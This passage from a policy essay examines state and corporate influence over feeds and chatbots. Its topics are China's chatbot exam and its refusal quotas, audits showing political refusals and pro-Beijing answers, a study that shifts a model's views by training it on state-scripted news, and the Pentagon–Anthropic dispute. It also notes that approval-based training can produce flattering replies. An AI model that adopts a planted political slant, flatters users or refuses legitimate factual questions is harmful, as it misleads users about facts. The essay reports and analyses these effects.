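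The evidence of a shift is weaker. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commission had delayed its decision on X while it negotiated over trade with Washington. The decision came almost seventeen months after the preliminary findings, which could reflect political caution or a slow, careful investigation. But the Commission did fine X, and in 2026 it issued preliminary findings against Meta despite the threats. So far, the public record shows an open attempt to weaken enforcement, and the most plausible effect is delay. A milder final decision against Meta than against TikTok on similar facts would be stronger evidence of a shift, since ByteDance still owns TikTok's European business.

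### Which safeguard blocks which route

Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, write that capture varies in kind as well as degree, and they recommend focusing on prevention. For feeds, a safeguard that works well against one kind of capture can be useless or even harmful against another.

| Safeguard | Companies weakening a rule | Rulers promoting themselves | News groups seeking extra weight | Foreign pressure |
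|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open data | Strong | Strong, if critics may publish | Strong | Weak |
| Independent audit | Strong, if the company doesn't choose the auditor | Weak, if auditors answer to the state | Moderate | Weak |
| Courts | Moderate | Strong, if judges can overrule the government | Moderate | Strong, if users can sue |
| Expiry dates | Harmful | Moderate, if the government can lose the vote | Strong | Harmful |

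Open data helps against the most routes of capture, because outsiders can look for a shift without asking permission. Lu and Pan could measure the state's presence on Douyin because the trending page and the verification labels were public. They couldn't have done the same for personal feeds, which only Douyin and each user can see. China is moving toward more disclosure, but mostly to officials. In June 2026 seven authorities promised to make platform algorithms more transparent, according to Yicai, and in July nine departments called on platforms to give regulators the algorithm data they need. Disclosure to regulators makes it harder for Meituan to evade a rule, but it doesn't let the public see how much official content regulators have requested.

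Audits have the same limit. Liu Jing, an official at China's Supreme People's Court, told Xinhua that regulators should have outside auditors inspect platforms' core parameters and operating data and keep trade secrets confidential. Such audits would catch selective compliance better than a company's own announcements do. Meituan, for example, now stops the delivery clock when riders wait at red lights in parts of Beijing, and reports that this added an average of 45 seconds to 4.24 million orders in less than three months. Riders told Xinhua that the clock doesn't stop at every light and that the feature works only in Meituan's own navigation software. An auditor with the operating data could count the waits the app misses. But if the CAC itself had a topic moved up the list, auditors who report only to the CAC couldn't tell the public.

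Sun Yu, a commentator at Science and Technology Daily, says that agreements between platforms and workers need monitoring before anyone can verify them or hold a company to them. If the workers' representatives could also see the audit results, neither the company nor the regulator could quietly drop a term.

Courts are slower and hear only the cases people bring, but they can act when a regulator won't. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch group, did not need the Commission's permission to sue Meta, so a trade threat against Brussels couldn't have stopped its case. Companies and governments can still pressure the people who sue, as the American entry bans on campaigners show.

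Expiry dates work best against privileges that a small group enjoys and everyone else barely notices. If a bonus for listed news outlets ended after three years unless parliament renewed it, publishers would have to show that readers had become better informed, and the excluded website could object. But an expiry date on a limit on repetitive dieting videos would help the companies it restricts. TikTok, or a foreign government acting for an American company, could end the limit just by delaying the renewal vote, and the teenagers it protects have no lobbyists to speed up the vote. The DSA has regular reviews but no expiry date, which suits a rule that companies want to lapse.

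## The same demands applied to chatbots

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek runs on a large language model, software that learns from huge amounts of text how to reply to users. China has required chatbots to follow official values since 2023, and since 2025 the United States has asked that the models its agencies buy be politically neutral. These rules can affect what people read more directly than rules about ranking do, because a chatbot writes the text itself.

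### From ranking items to writing one

In the earlier example, videos A and B existed before the feed ranked them, and a viewer who was shown B could still search for A. A chatbot writes its reply, and the user normally sees only that one. If a state's demand changes the reply, the user has no other version to look up.

| | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Other people's posts and videos | Text that the model composes |
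| What the user sees | Dozens of items in order | One reply |
| Evidence of what the user wants | Mostly past behaviour | Mostly the request itself |
| Where values enter | Ranking weights, filters, editors | Training data, written principles, graders, filters |

A model first learns to predict text, so the mix of sources in its training data affects what it later writes about China or any other subject. The company then trains it on replies that people or other models score against written principles. The company can also add standing instructions that users don't see, and filters that block certain questions or replies. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, shows a case where the system returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

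An official value can enter the graders' score much as it entered a feed's:

score = helpfulness + λ × v

A common training method makes high-scoring replies more likely while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. A number called β (beta) sets how strongly the method resists change. If graders find two replies equally helpful and only one has the official mark, then in the ideal case:

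new odds of the marked reply = old odds × e^(λ/β)

Suppose a model gives the official reply 10 percent of the time, or at odds of 1 to 9, when asked whether China is a democracy.

| λ/β | Share of official replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 5 | 94% |

A λ of 0.30 or less left the order of the two videos in the feed unchanged, but even a small λ in training changes some of a chatbot's replies. A user who gets the official reply can't tell whether the model would have given it anyway.

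Training data can have this effect without any grader. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports a study in Nature in which researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 Chinese news texts that followed a state script. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time. After training on 64,000 texts, it described China as democratic, while the original had called it an autocracy.

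### China's exam for chatbots

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, require services to adhere to "core socialist values". Article 4 also bans content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. A draft from April 2023 included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, which the final text dropped, according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. Violations fall under other laws, as do breaches of the duty to promote mainstream values in feeds. Under the final text, companies must take effective measures toward its goals, but they don't have to succeed in every case. This is more realistic, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

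The Measures reuse the filing system for services that can influence public opinion, but they require a chatbot's owner to complete a security assessment and file before launch instead of after it. In 2024, 238 generative AI services completed the process. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* puts the total at 611 by November 2025, and Zhuang put it at more than 1,300 in December 2026. He counts over 5 billion registered users, or more than four accounts for every internet user in China.

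A national test standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), includes the numbers that the rules for feeds lack. It is formally a recommendation, but its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values, and the others include discrimination, stolen trade secrets and unreliable medical information.

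| What the test checks | Questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Content of replies | At least 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90 percent mark leaves room for many wrong answers on politics. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 400 on socialist values, so a random sample of 1,000 from it could contain only about 200. A model could get half of these wrong and still pass if it made no other mistakes. The refusal test is much stricter, since a model can wrongly answer only 15 of 300 forbidden questions.

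The questions a model must answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A platform can avoid a contested subject by leaving it off the front page, but a company can't pass the test by having its chatbot avoid politics. The chatbot has to discuss the political system without harming the national image. Plain facts could be enough, but when a question invites criticism, the official view is the safest reply.

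The standard also covers training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that includes violations of socialist values. An archive of foreign reporting on Chinese politics could easily exceed that limit, and excluding it would affect the model before any grader scored a reply.

Alibaba, Baidu, Kuaishou and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. Companies can use it to build the question banks for their own assessments, and they have an obvious reason to make those questions easy. The CAC also runs checks. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment account of audits that focused on replies to politically sensitive questions. After a campaign in 2025, the CAC reported that the AI company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and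 that other companies had improved their blocking of political content.

### What Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked and events that the government had censored on social media. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five foreign models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent.

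Some Chinese models also gave wrong answers. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

To test whether regulation was the cause, Pan and Xu compared refusals on 30 less sensitive topics, where the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller. Refusals also differed less between Chinese and English prompts to the same model than between Chinese and foreign models. Weaker technology or Chinese-language data alone would not produce this pattern. ChatGLM, whose tested version predates the Measures, refused least among the Chinese models, but its academic origins could also explain that. The study doesn't prove that the rules caused the refusals, and seven of its nine models date from 2023.

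An overall refusal rate doesn't show which topics a chatbot refuses to discuss. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of English prompts and 2.7 percent of Chinese ones between July and September 2025, a lower rate than the 3.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But DeepSeek's refusals included a strong cluster on Chinese political topics, such as free speech and the persecution of intellectuals.

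Tests of what models assert show a similar tilt. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from November 2025, and found that its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when given in Chinese and 7 percent when given in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models out of ten on Taiwan's sovereignty, and all six Chinese models failed. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max got zero in both languages, while MiniMax M2 got five in Chinese and six in English.

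These scores depend on what the testers count as a good answer. CAISI belongs to a rival government, and Taiwan's status is a political dispute. A score of zero is good evidence that a model repeats Beijing's position, but it doesn't measure the model's general accuracy.

Models from elsewhere have political leanings too. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and rated how favourable each description was. The models' leanings differed by region, and the American models also differed among themselves over progressive values.

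American models can even reproduce Chinese restrictions. In the Nature study, Claude Opus's Chinese-language answer was the more favourable one to China's leaders and institutions 88 percent of the time, and GPT-4o's was 84 percent of the time. Meta's Oversight Board, testing from Australia, asked ten models to write political criticism such as protest flyers. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Two of them, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none, so a company can avoid the problem. Osmonbekov notes that neither study shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies.

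### Washington as a customer

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order that requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". It also lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of ideological bias, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). Naming one side's ideas as bias gives vendors a reason to check more carefully for that side's errors than for the other's.

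The guidance that followed in December is more restrained. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies to request a vendor's acceptable-use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way to report biased replies. Agencies can also ask for the model's standing instructions, the vendor's bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the guidance resembles the usual treatment of high-risk contracts and uses the word "woke" only when citing the order's title.

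Unlike China's standard, the guidance has no question bank or pass mark. It also allows a developer to build in an ideological judgment if the user asked for it or can readily see it, so disclosure can be enough. But Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves, much as the DSA lets platforms assess their own risks. The guidance expires after two years unless the White House budget director decides otherwise, which is a weak limit because the director's own office issued it.

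The order covers what the government buys for its own use, and a company can decline the contract or sell the public a different model. A Chinese company, by contrast, can't lawfully launch a public chatbot of this kind without filing. The American terms could still reach the public indirectly, because training one model for everyone costs less than training two.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The guidance doesn't bind national security systems, and the largest American dispute over a chatbot's limits involved national security use. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic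 could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

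Two courts have since ruled on designations made under two different laws. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It thought a genuine fear of sabotage was hard to reconcile with the government's threat to treat the company as essential to national security. But it noted that nobody disputed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

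On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the law as covering the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. They also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

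Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms, because the law lists the word alongside others such as "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's argument about training would apply to nearly any company that keeps updating its own model, so Henderson's warning is serious. The government's best reply is that other contractors build Claude into their products, so ending its own contract would have left the model in government systems. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights, but a company has a good claim to decline work it considers dangerous. The government can respect both claims by buying from a competitor, whereas a security label also penalises the company for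 refusing.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### A goal the company publishes

Where no state intervenes, the company decides what its chatbot should aim for, and some companies publish their decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the version of 29 October 2026, which has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that, within boundaries OpenAI sets, the model should serve what people value and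 ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it. OpenAI also dropped much of the spec's detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need to use judgment in cases their instructions don't cover.

A reader learns more about the intended goal from this document than from Weibo's entry in the Chinese registry, but some of the same gaps remain. If someone asks for a very strict diet, faithfulness is a reason to write it, but care is a reason to be cautious. The five values don't specify how much risk is too much, just as Weibo's formula includes a coefficient whose size isn't given. Training may also fail to produce the behaviour the document describes.

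Still, a critic can compare ChatGPT's replies with the document OpenAI published and show where they differ. That makes it easier to hold the company to its promises, but OpenAI can rewrite the document without giving users a say.

### Requests, rivals and missing labels

A chatbot's user usually says what she wants, whereas a feed infers it from what she watched. This weakens one argument for paternalism. Someone still watching a feed at one in the morning may have drifted past her own bedtime, but someone who types a question has made a more deliberate choice. Refusing her for her own good overrides an explicit request, so it needs a stronger justification than ending autoplay does. But training a chatbot on users' approval can recreate the feed's problem, because a flattering reply may earn more approval than the accurate one the user wanted.

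Political refusals, like most promotion of mainstream values in feeds, aren't paternalistic, because they don't protect the user from harm. Learning who Liu Xiaobo was doesn't hurt a student. Pan and Xu argue that such censorship does the most damage to people who know little about a subject and want basic facts. These people can at least tell from a refusal that something is missing, but they can't tell that from the reply about a Japanese scientist.

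Companies have a somewhat better claim to set a chatbot's values than a feed's, because users can leave more easily. Someone who distrusts Claude's answer can ask Gemini within a minute without losing access to friends' posts. China blocks ChatGPT, however, and the domestic services that replace it must follow the same rules, so users there are much less likely to find different political limits by switching companies.

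Outsiders can also detect bias more easily in a chatbot than in a personal feed, because they can send the same questions to many models. Such tests are a useful check on companies that assess themselves, provided the questions keep changing so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

Tracing the source of a bias is harder. Douyin labels official accounts, but a chatbot's sentence has no label showing which texts influenced it. When state media shape an American model through its training data, they may change what users read without anyone deliberately trying to influence the company. By Carpenter and Moss's test, that isn't capture, and safeguards against lobbying wouldn't prevent it. Developers would have to examine their data and test their models in each language their users speak.
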